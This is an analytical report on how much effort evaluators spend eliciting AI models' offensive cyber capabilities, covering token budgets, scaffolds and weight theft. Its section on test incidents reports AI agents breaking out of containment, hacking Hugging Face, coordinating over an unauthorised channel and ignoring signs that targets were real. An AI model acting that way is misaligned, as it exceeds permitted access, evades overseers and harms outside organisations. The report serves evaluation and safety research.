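Thieves may also steal a closed model's weights. The safeguards would then give little protection. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that an attacker who has the weights can often remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. An amateur probably can't break into a leading AI company, so whoever steals the weights is likely to have skilled staff and money to spend on elicitation. Even a supporter of matched elicitation should therefore test at or near maximum effort for this case. The developer can still decide that theft is too unlikely to affect the release decision, particularly if its security is good.

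A mistaken release matters less if attackers will soon have an equally capable model from elsewhere. Zhang cites the research institute Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months to a year. On that estimate, keeping a leading model's weights private mostly gives defenders time to fix their systems. That time may be valuable, but L should include only the damage attackers would do before they could switch to another model.

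### Methods that appear after the test

Attackers may use a model for years, with scaffolds, tools and training methods that didn't exist when evaluators tested it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives this as a reason for significant elicitation before deployment, because a later technique could otherwise reveal that a model has lacked safeguards it needed.

Elicitation could have a large effect. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites METR's work on certain agent tasks, where elicitation made much more difference than the model version. On such tasks, giving an old model a new scaffold could improve performance more than switching to the next release would.

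Even a small yearly chance that attackers will reach the higher level of effort adds up over a model's life. At 1% a year, the chance over three years is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, which is above the 2% threshold in the illustration. Falling prices would also raise the yearly chance.

High effort today solves only part of this problem, because evaluators can't test with methods that don't exist yet. A month of expert work might show roughly what an ordinary user will be able to do with next year's standard scaffold, but evaluators can't easily know how far ahead of today's attackers they need to be. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes exceeding an attacker's effort as conservative but probably excessive, and leaves open how much effort is right.

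Developers of closed models can repeat the test when a better elicitation method appears and tighten the safeguards if necessary. Retesting a model with public weights can warn defenders, but the developer can't withdraw the released weights. So the prospect of better methods is a strong reason for extra effort before an open release, and a weaker one before a closed release if the developer does retest.

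### Many attackers and few evaluators

An evaluation team is small and has a deadline, while a popular model may attract thousands of people who want to misuse it. Suppose each attacker has a 1% chance of finding a prompt or scaffold that makes the model dangerous. If 200 of them try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If that attacker publishes or sells the method, the others can use it too.

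Shared tools are a particular problem for matched elicitation. A test matched to an amateur shows what one person can do alone, but amateurs also use what the most skilled among them have posted online. An evaluator who ignores these tools will underestimate nearly all low-skilled attackers.

However, real attackers don't search independently. Many copy the same public techniques and get stuck in the same places, so 200 attackers may make far fewer than 200 separate searches. Having many attackers also helps mainly with methods that are easy to try. Two hundred amateurs can test many prompts, but together they still can't fine-tune a large model. Evaluators have some advantages over attackers, since they can switch off safeguards, get help from the developer and use the model itself to search for better methods. The large number of attackers is therefore a good reason to test a wide range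 of prompts and scaffolds that are easy to try, but a weaker reason to use the most resource-intensive methods.

### What a failure at maximum effort proves

Maximum elicitation could spare evaluators from testing separately for each weaker attacker. If a model fails even with an evaluator's full effort, attackers who can do less should fail too. Zhang's scheme has 12,500 attacker profiles, so this could save a lot of work.

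A maximum-effort test can rule out a dangerous capability only for attackers who can do less than the evaluator. A team that spends $100,000 on a test can't rule out what a state agency could do with $10 million. More effort also doesn't always produce a higher score. For example, an agent that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens before it finishes. To account for this, METR's guidelines have evaluators use whichever version of the model and scaffold performs best.

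A model can also fail every attempt by chance at a task it is able to do. If it fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. After 50 failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. An attacker who can restart the target at will may succeed with only a few dozen more attempts than the evaluator made.

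Some experts doubt that tests can show a model is safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic wrote that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that ruling out the next capability threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. Although Anthropic was not writing about cyberattacks, its evaluators had the same problem of proving that a model lacks a capability.

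With the newest models, evaluators more often have to work out what a success means. After a result like GPT-6.2 Astra's on AISI's hardest range, they have to test again with less elicitation effort to find out whether a lone criminal could do the same.

It may be quicker to start with little effort. If a model succeeds with the resources an amateur would have, every better-equipped attacker can succeed with it too, and the evaluator can skip the more demanding tests. Maximum effort is then worthwhile only if the model fails the low-effort test. Evaluators who follow this order don't always test at maximum effort, but they keep the main benefit of doing so for models that might be safe.

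### Expense and over-restriction

Testing every model at maximum effort would require a developer that releases several models a year to pay for tokens, fine-tuning and expert time for each one. METR's method reduces this cost because evaluators estimate what more work would achieve without doing all of it. Evaluators can also use less effort and a wider safety margin for a model that is far below the threshold. If it can't solve even the easiest tasks, a better scaffold is unlikely to make it dangerous. Using less effort becomes unreliable near the threshold, because the difference between decent and excellent elicitation is hard to predict and could decide the result.

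Over-restriction is a more serious objection because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face responded with the help of a Chinese model that it ran itself, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). In OpenAI's disclosure (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for every defender to have broad access to AI.

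If restrictions slow defenders down, C includes the damage from attacks the defenders would otherwise have stopped. Raising C from 2 to 10 in the illustration moves the threshold from 2% to 10%, so a small chance of misuse no longer justifies restricting the model.

Supporters of maximum elicitation can reply that testing a model hard doesn't oblige anyone to restrict it for everybody. OpenAI, for example, has a trusted-access programme for defenders, and added Hugging Face to it after the incident. This is a good reply if the developer decides on restrictions separately from the test results. If its policy automatically requires safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, harder testing leads to tighter restrictions, even if few attackers could match the effort.

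### Dangerous tools and test agents that reached outside systems

A maximum-effort test can leave behind things an attacker would want, such as a model that no longer refuses requests, a scaffold designed to get the most out of it, and working attacks on previously unknown flaws. Anyone who stole these would benefit from the work the evaluators had done to adapt the model. Evaluators can delete their tools after a test, limit who has access to the model, and report new flaws to the software's makers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disclosed the flaws its models had found and deactivated, encrypted and restricted access to the unreleased model involved. Using more outside testers would ease the shortage of evaluators but would also give thieves more places to steal from.

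The agents themselves can do damage during a test. OpenAI ran the test behind the Hugging Face incident without its usual misuse filters to "estimate maximal cyber capabilities". It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet, but they exploited flaws in OpenAI's research systems, got online, and broke into Hugging Face in search of solutions to the test.

OpenAI later traced the incident mainly to agents that used very high reasoning effort, many of which were working on tasks that may have been unsolvable. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other through an unauthorised channel.

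Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in test environments built by Irregular had left the connection open. At first Anthropic mostly blamed this operational failure. In September 2026, after finding a fourth incident, it concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task.

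AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. The developers' misuse filters were switched off because AISI wanted to measure the models' maximum capability. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of that model's 43 runs. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

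Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Lower-effort tests also carry risk, since evaluators often switch off safeguards for those too. But the conditions that help evaluators measure a model's maximum capability also seem to make incidents more likely. OpenAI found that some agents tried riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product.

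Evaluators have since tightened their procedures. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and is given tools during testing. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. AISI is adding live monitoring, and its testers must now justify giving an agent internet access.

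These measures can conflict with the aim of the test. Real attackers have the internet, so an agent without it may score lower than it would if an attacker used it. AISI hopes to preserve realism by controlling more precisely what agents can reach. Anthropic wants a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk, and says that testing without safeguards is safe only with proper containment.

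The earlier calculation can include the risk of an incident as part of the test's expected cost. In the illustration, a high-effort test was worth up to 1.8. If it costs 0.5 to run and has a 1% chance of causing an incident that costs 50, its expected cost is 1.0 and the developer should still run it. With a 3% chance, the expected cost is 2.0, which is more than the test is worth. Whether maximum elicitation is worthwhile can therefore depend on how well the test is contained.

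Companies also face legal risk. In October 2026 the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of their models. It had already found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

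The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened during tests. But Stanciuc writes that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. Fines on that basis might push companies to isolate their tests better, but they might also push companies to run easier tests with the safeguards left on, which would make under-elicitation more common.

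## How much longer runs and more attempts raise the score

Raising a token budget or running an agent a second time takes almost no skill, since the operator only has to change a setting and wait. If this alone raises scores a great deal, even unskilled attackers can use much of a model's capability, and tests with small budgets understate the danger they pose.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* shows that the operator may have to contribute very little. RAND gave people eight hours to solve hard CTFs with chatbots based on the best models of August 2025. Both novices and technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity, found the tasks very difficult. People with no cyber expertise can now solve all of the same CTFs with ready-made agents. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had agents write more than 40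 working exploits, and predicts that a group's capacity to attack will soon depend on how many tokens it can process rather than how many hackers it employs.

### Success rates up to 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, extra tokens seldom helped much because agents lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes how AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true. Each ran a subset of its own private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one pass through the agent's loop. Both used context compaction or a similar method.

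The recent models scored higher with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models improved too, but by less.

AISI found that success grows roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens might solve 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points for each. If the pattern continued, the same model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%. A small cap can therefore hide a lot of capability, but the last few points always take the most tokens. (At the 50-million cap, AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average.)

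AISI says it made enough runs to show the effect but too few to estimate exact success rates. It also can't say how much of the gain comes from the scaffold and how much from the model, although models in the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a large budget. The choice of tasks probably matters too, because a set with many hard tasks will show more late successes than a set with many easy ones. Outsiders can't inspect either organisation's private tasks.

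### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues looked at a wider range of models and subjects. They ran six models on five benchmarks covering command-line work, software engineering, mathematics, medicine and academic questions, with five attempts per task under each of two feedback conditions. They added AISI's existing cyber data, which covers ten models on the 71 CTFs and five models on The Last Ones, also with five attempts each. Together, the seven benchmarks cover 12 different models.

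For each attempt, they recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first solved the task. Averaging over attempts gives the share of tasks solved at every budget up to the cap. To decide whether a curve was still rising at the cap, they measured how much the last doubling of the budget had added:

$$g = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

Here y is the score in percentage points, and g is its rate of improvement per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counted as flat if g was below 1, meaning the last doubling of tokens added less than 0.3 points.

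By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the CTFs at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five were still improving at 100 million.

However, the test for flatness is strict. Each model made 355 attempts at the CTFs (71 tasks, five times each), so two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens are enough to make g larger than 1. The result is good evidence that none of the ten models had reached its capability ceiling at 50 million tokens, but it doesn't show that all of them could have scored much higher with more.

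Newer models also gained more from a larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs. On CTFs of average difficulty, their estimates imply that reach rose by 49 percentage points between the oldest and the newest model, and reliability by 22 points. The number of tokens a model writes per solution fell by about three-quarters. Reach rose most on the hardest tasks.

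Newer models need fewer tokens but benefit more from extra ones, because they solve the easy tasks quickly and then have a chance at hard tasks that older models can't solve at any budget tested. AISI's *More compute, more capability* helps explain why those hard tasks need so many tokens. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed rose with the time a skilled human would take, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

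### How the budget changes a time horizon

Evaluators often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Length here means how long a human expert would take, and not how long the model runs. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its CTFs and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Evaluators then fit a curve relating success to length, usually of the form

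$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log_2 h)}}$$

where h is the human time, a reflects the model's general ability and b reflects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the h at which P equals 0.8. At 2.5 million tokens per task, for example, AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That means the model would succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

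To estimate the horizon at a smaller budget, evaluators can count any success that used more tokens than that budget as a failure and refit the curve. AISI did this for several budgets. For the best current models, the 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. For another recent model, it rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. In both cases, 20 times as many tokens made the horizon six or seven times longer, so each doubling of the horizon took roughly three times the tokens.

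The token budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, at the lower budget, that horizons double every 4.7 months. That estimate covers a longer period, but as a rough illustration, if a 4.7-month trend became 60% steeper, horizons would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. A government that planned its defences around the slower trend could fall behind within a few months.

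The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours, so the estimate is longer than any task the models attempted. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. The 2-hour figure isn't a hard limit, since AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of those long tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. A horizon summarizes a whole set of tasks, and models fail some short tasks while solving some long ones.

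Lyptus Research found a similar effect in a separate study, which used 291 different tasks and involved ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours at 10 million. The 50% reliability threshold is lower than AISI's and gives longer horizons for the same model, so only the increases are comparable. Five times the tokens made the horizon 3.4 times longer, a slightly better return than in AISI's data.

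### Long attacks on simulated networks

The token budget matters even more on The Last Ones than on CTFs, because an agent that stops early can't finish the 32-step attack. No model that AISI tested completed the range with less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million, a generous cap compared with most published tests, would have reported that no model could complete the range.

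More tokens did not make up for a weaker model. AISI found that, with the same 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview completed 22. A later version of Mythos Preview then finished the range in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance. But the later version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, while the earlier one got stuck every time. AISI concludes that a new version of the same model can noticeably change an estimate, even without a new release.

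The evidence conflicts on whether Mythos Preview would benefit from more than 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. In April, AISI reported that the earlier version was still improving at that limit, but McFadyen and colleagues tested the later version and classed its curve as flat. The model made five attempts at the 32-step task, and a single extra step in the second half of the budget would have counted as an improvement, so it must have stalled by about 50 million tokens. The later version may get stuck less often early on and so have less to gain from more tokens. The Last Ones may also contain a few steps that stop some attempts completely.

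Only the Astra models ever solved Zero Energy, AISI's harder range, so the choice of model decided the result there. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so the range may have been somewhat easier than AISI intended. The model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. The range had no security team, but a real company's team would have had those hours to notice the intrusion. Long runs probably help less against a monitored network, because every extra command could set off an alarm.

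### Knowing when the attack has worked

In McFadyen and colleagues' cyber data, the models received a signal from the test software when they succeeded, an advantage that an attacker may lack. For the other five benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared runs with this signal to runs where the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

The benefit of telling models whether each answer was right depended on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points with this signal and 9 points without it. On TerminalBench, which consists of command-line tasks, the gains were 12 and 8 points, and the signal made no statistically significant difference to whether models eventually succeeded. But models made 90% of their gains within five submissions with the signal and needed up to 14 without it.

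Hacking is more like TerminalBench than an exam because an agent can run a command and see what happens. TerminalBench scores should carry over fairly well to steps where an attacker can tell at once that the step has worked, such as using a stolen password.

Attackers often lack the signal at other stages. An exploit that works on a replica may fail on the real system because the version or settings differ. Defenders sometimes set up decoy servers with false data, and an agent that copies a fake database may stop there and report success. An intruder also gets no alert when a security team notices the break-in and starts watching. For tasks like these, a test that confirms success will overstate what an unattended agent can do, though a human who checks the agent's work can provide some of the missing feedback.

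### One long run or several short ones

An operator with a fixed number of tokens can use them serially, in one long attempt, or in parallel, on several shorter attempts that each start from scratch. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two on the five non-cyber benchmarks by splitting the same total budget among up to ten attempts. A task counted as solved if any attempt solved it. The table also shows how much models gained from a larger single-attempt budget than published tests typically use.

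| Benchmark | Gain from a larger budget per attempt | Solved in one long attempt | Solved in ten short attempts with the same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command line) | 1.3 points, from 7.3 to 10 million tokens | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 0.3 points, from 16 to 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 11.7 points, from 1 to 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
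| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 11.9 points, from 64,000 to 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 points, from 16,000 to 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Several short attempts did much better than one long attempt on medical and academic questions, where a model can produce a complete answer quickly and a fresh start may lead to a different one. On the other three benchmarks, the advantage was small and appeared only near the largest budgets. At smaller budgets, one long attempt did better because each short attempt ended before the model had made meaningful progress. Newer models generally benefited less from splitting the budget. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one on both TerminalBench and FrontierMath.

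Nobody has published the same comparison for AISI's cyber tasks, but the results on The Last Ones allow a rough one. The first version of Mythos Preview had a pass@3 of 71% on that range with 100 million tokens per attempt, or 300 million in total. Splitting the same 300 million tokens into thirty attempts of 10 million would almost certainly have failed, since no model finished with less than 30 million. For long attacks, extra attempts help only if each one has enough tokens to reach the end.

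Once attempts are long enough, repeating them helps a good deal. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tests whether agents can identify a flaw from the software patch that fixed it and then write a working exploit for that flaw. OpenAI's Codex agent ran three times on each of 20 tasks. It produced a working exploit for 11.7% of tasks with one run, 20% with two and 25% with three. If each run had had an 11.7% chance of success on every task, three runs would have given about 31%. The actual figure was lower because all seven successful runs were on the same five tasks. More runs might solve a few of the other 15, but three failures per task are too few to tell which ones the agent could solve.

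Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra show a similar gap on longer attacks. In CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage scenarios, the model succeeded in 59% of attempts on average but solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

### Where more tokens add little

Some models solve nearly everything they can before the budget runs out. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models on Cybench, a public set of 39 CTFs, with a spending cap for each attempt. Raising the cap from $0.80 to $2.10 lifted the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash from 76.1% to 86.4%. GPT-5.5 reached 94.1%, and most of its successes cost less than $0.80. On an easy test, then, a larger budget can let a weaker model nearly catch up with a stronger one, and the ranking may reflect the cap more than the models' abilities.

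Defenders may get less from extra tokens than attackers do. The same researchers had agents investigate a simulated intrusion by searching a company's security logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made hundreds more searches and other tool calls. The best model scored 93.9%, so there was room for improvement. This result covers one model on one old public dataset, but it suggests that choosing searches carefully matters more in this kind of work than running many of them.

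Larger budgets can't get past a refusal either. In the Cybench runs, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using any tools and scored zero. Kassianik and colleagues counted 106 refusals in GPT-5.6 Sol's 117 attempts. The model solved all 11 of the others, so refusals account for its low score of 9.4%, which could be mistaken for weak capability.

When a model fails the hardest tasks, it is often unclear whether it lacked the ability or needed more tokens. Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the most difficult group, called Elite. Irregular didn't report a token or turn limit for these results, so readers can't judge whether longer runs would have helped.

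Two other results from late 2026 suggest that how much a larger budget helps depends on the type of flaw. *AgentXploit* (2026) covers attacks on software that runs AI agents. Giving Codex four times its usual token cap raised its success rate on a single attempt from 38.4% to 45.8%, or about 4 points per doubling. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) covers business-logic flaws, where a program works as written but its rules let someone do what they shouldn't, such as open another customer's records. Its standard limits were 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. In 139 attempts with larger limits, agents succeeded eight times, and five of those successes came within the standard limits.

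One failed attempt from the second group shows how an agent can waste a large budget. GPT-5.6 Sol spent 238 turns on n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. It tried 10,000 identification numbers in sequence and probed the login system and several other common weak points. It never worked out which user should have been barred from which data, and ran out of time without proposing a flaw. AISI believes extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. An agent looking for a business-logic flaw can send as many requests as it likes, but it can't learn from the replies what the company meant to forbid.

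## How much better scaffolds, tools, training and expert work raise the score

Anyone can raise a token budget, but it takes skill or preparation to write a scaffold, build hacking tools, fine-tune a model or work out why it keeps failing. If this work raises scores greatly and only strong attackers can do it, evaluators have good reason to run separate tests for strong and weak attackers. If a coding agent that anyone can download gives most of the benefit, one test can represent many attackers.

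### Five ways to improve an agent

Wei and colleagues studied how far an attacker with some computing power could improve an agent without a stronger model to learn from or hints from experts. They excluded such help because it would make it unclear whether the danger came from the model or from the help.

Wei and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight coding model, in an existing CTF scaffold. The tasks came from InterCode CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. They dropped ten unsolvable tasks, most of which needed servers that no longer worked, and split the rest into 54 practice tasks and 36 test tasks of similar difficulty. With up to 20 rounds per attempt, the original agent solved 58% of the test tasks on a single attempt.

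During an attack, the attacker can start over after each failure, allow more rounds per attempt, or refine the prompt. In prompt refinement, the model reads the log of its last failed attempt and writes a note with one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The scaffold adds this note to the instructions for the next attempt.

Before an attack, the attacker can fine-tune the model on its 33 successful practice attempts (self-training) or have it redesign its own scaffold (workflow refinement).

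| Method | Cost in H100 hours (one hour on one high-end AI chip) | Average number of the 36 test tasks left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 15.1 or 16.2 after one attempt, depending on which runs are averaged |
| Repeated attempts | 8 hours for up to 33 attempts per task | 7.0 after ten attempts |
| More rounds per attempt | 2.5 hours at 40 rounds, where scores stopped rising | 15.1 after one attempt of 30 rounds |
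| Prompt refinement | 8 hours for up to 15 attempts per task | 6.7 after ten attempts |
| Self-training | 7.1 hours | 16.8 after one attempt |
| Workflow refinement | About 2.1 hours per new workflow, plus 1.3 for the final test | 13.2 after one attempt with the second workflow |

With 8 H100 hours, which cost less than $36, the best method raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms. Starting from 58%, that means solving about 81% of the tasks.

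### Why prompt refinement came first

Wei and colleagues rank prompt refinement as the most dangerous of the five methods. An agent that starts each attempt from scratch can keep making the same mistake, while a note about the last failure steers it towards something new. The note adds only one step to each attempt.

Wei and colleagues' failure counts show a small advantage for refinement over plain repetition. After ten attempts, refinement had solved 81.4% of the tasks and plain repetition 80.6%. Repetition alone gave a relative gain of 39%. Refinement's lead was largest after five attempts, at just under one task out of 36. Failures caused by badly formatted output fell just as far under plain repetition as under refinement, though they credit refinement with nearly eliminating them. The same 8 hours also allow more than twice as many plain attempts as refined ones.

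The $36 result therefore mostly shows the effect of repeated attempts, which take no skill. Refinement may still help an attacker who can make only a few attempts, but it can't help on the first one, so it is of little use against a target where failed attempts have lasting consequences.

### What training and workflow search cost

Self-training and workflow refinement use more compute because the agent has to practise before it attacks. For self-training, collecting the successful attempts took 1.7 H100 hours, fine-tuning took 4.3 and the final test took 1.1. That left time in the 8-hour budget for only about three more attempts per task. Workflow refinement needs no training, but the agent tried each new workflow five times on each of the 54 practice tasks (270 attempts) to get a usable score. Testing three new workflows would use nearly the whole budget.

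The evidence that self-training helped is contradictory. Wei and colleagues write that the model did consistently better after five passes through the training data, but by their counts it left slightly more tasks unsolved on a single attempt, 16.8 compared with 16.2. That difference is too small to mean much, because their two averages for the unmodified agent differ by more. After ten passes, the model was twice as likely as before to get stuck repeating one command. Thirty-three training examples were probably too few to teach it much about hacking.

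Refining the workflow raised the single-attempt success rate from 55% to 63% with the second new workflow, and the ninth did no better. The second workflow eliminated failures from bad formatting and wrong flags, though more attempts ran out of rounds. Because the improved agent succeeds more often on its first attempt, workflow refinement also works against targets that keep their state between attempts.

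These results don't carry over easily to harder tasks. On a single attempt, the same agent failed about 37 of the 40 tasks in Cybench and 194 of the 200 in a set from a New York University competition, and allowing 30 rounds instead of 20 changed almost nothing. Wei and colleagues tried the three more elaborate methods only on the high-school puzzles. Their study therefore shows that a small sum can make a weak agent more reliable on tasks it can nearly do, but not that $36 would make hard tasks possible. The $36 excludes the time researchers spent writing the training and search programs. Current models probably make fewer formatting errors, which leaves less to fix, but they should also be better at improving their own workflows.

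### Different scaffolds around the same model

A scaffold can matter much more in a large network than in a puzzle. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested agents on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. Agents earned points for each flaw they found, with more for difficult and serious ones. With GPT-5 as the model, the researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS, scored 53.2, OpenAI's Codex scored 38.6, and a simpler scaffold called CyAgent scored 19.4. ARTEMIS beat five of the ten human professionals in the study, while GPT-5 in CyAgent had the lowest score of any agent or person who was scored.

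ARTEMIS has a supervisor that hands out work to other agents, and a separate step that checks their findings. It can also summarise its progress, clear its memory and continue, so it worked for the full ten hours that counted. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours. Some of ARTEMIS's lead therefore comes from running longer, which the weaker scaffolds couldn't do. The scores also rest on few findings. By the published percentages, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 had about six valid findings and the other two had four each, so one more run could have changed the gaps considerably.

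On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. They hadn't expected a large gain, because ARTEMIS helps a model organise long work but doesn't add to its knowledge of hacking. An evaluator who tested both scaffolds only on CTFs could wrongly conclude that a good scaffold makes no difference to an attack on a company.

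Sometimes the better scaffold is also the easiest to get. *SWE-Test* (2026) covers tasks in which an agent has to find an input that sends a program down a particular path, a common step in finding flaws. Kimi-K2.6 solved 16.7% of them in its developer's own coding agent but only 3.7% in a neutral scaffold called Terminus 2. For Qwen3.7-Max the figures were 13.3% and zero. Kimi-K2.6 used its tools more often in Terminus 2, so a lack of effort doesn't explain its lower score there. Two models are thin evidence, but an evaluator who picks a neutral scaffold for a fair comparison may underestimate what even an amateur could do with the model, since an amateur would probably use the developer's agent.

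Specialist scaffolds don't always do better than general ones. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) tested five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks with the same mid-level model. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops security agents, but its purpose-built CAI solved only seven tasks, while the general coding agents Claude Code and Codex each solved 15. CAI had a limit of $10 and 100 turns per task, which may explain part of the gap. Another scaffold, which a language model had rewritten over many rounds of testing, solved ten, even though those rounds had used Cybench tasks.

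Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then ran four scaffolds side by side. Together they solved 17 tasks, or 19 when they could share notes. Comparing these totals with 15 is not quite fair to the single scaffolds, because four agents get four chances at each task. The two extra tasks solved with shared notes could also be luck. If the benefit is real, combining existing scaffolds is a much easier way to raise the score than designing a good new one.

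More data is available for software engineering. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, a set of 500 programming tasks. Among models submitted with more than one scaffold, the typical gap between a model's best and worst results is 15.6 percentage points. Resubmitting the same model in the same scaffold later typically changed the result by 5.4 points, so random variation and scaffold updates can't explain the whole gap. But the leaderboard is not a controlled experiment, because people chose which combinations to submit.

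### Purpose-built tools

Incalmo, a toolkit from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, is the clearest case of tools making up for what a model lacks. The model chooses the next step, such as looking for other machines, and Incalmo turns it into exact commands. The researchers tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. No model completed an attack on any network without Incalmo, but with it, models completed attacks on five networks and partly succeeded on four.

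The researchers made some of the tools with these particular networks in mind, so part of the gain came from knowledge of the targets. The networks also had no active defenders. The result still seems to support considering expert and amateur attackers separately, because building such a toolkit takes experts. A state agency that had studied a company's network could prepare in a similar way, but an amateur couldn't.

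Newer models can do some of this work themselves. Anthropic compared two of its models on a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Given only a command line and standard hacking tools, Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave up before finding the machines it was supposed to attack, although it succeeded with Incalmo. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded with the standard tools alone in two of five attempts. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, January 2026) cited this result as a reason to install security updates promptly, since the simulated attack uses a flaw that was already public.

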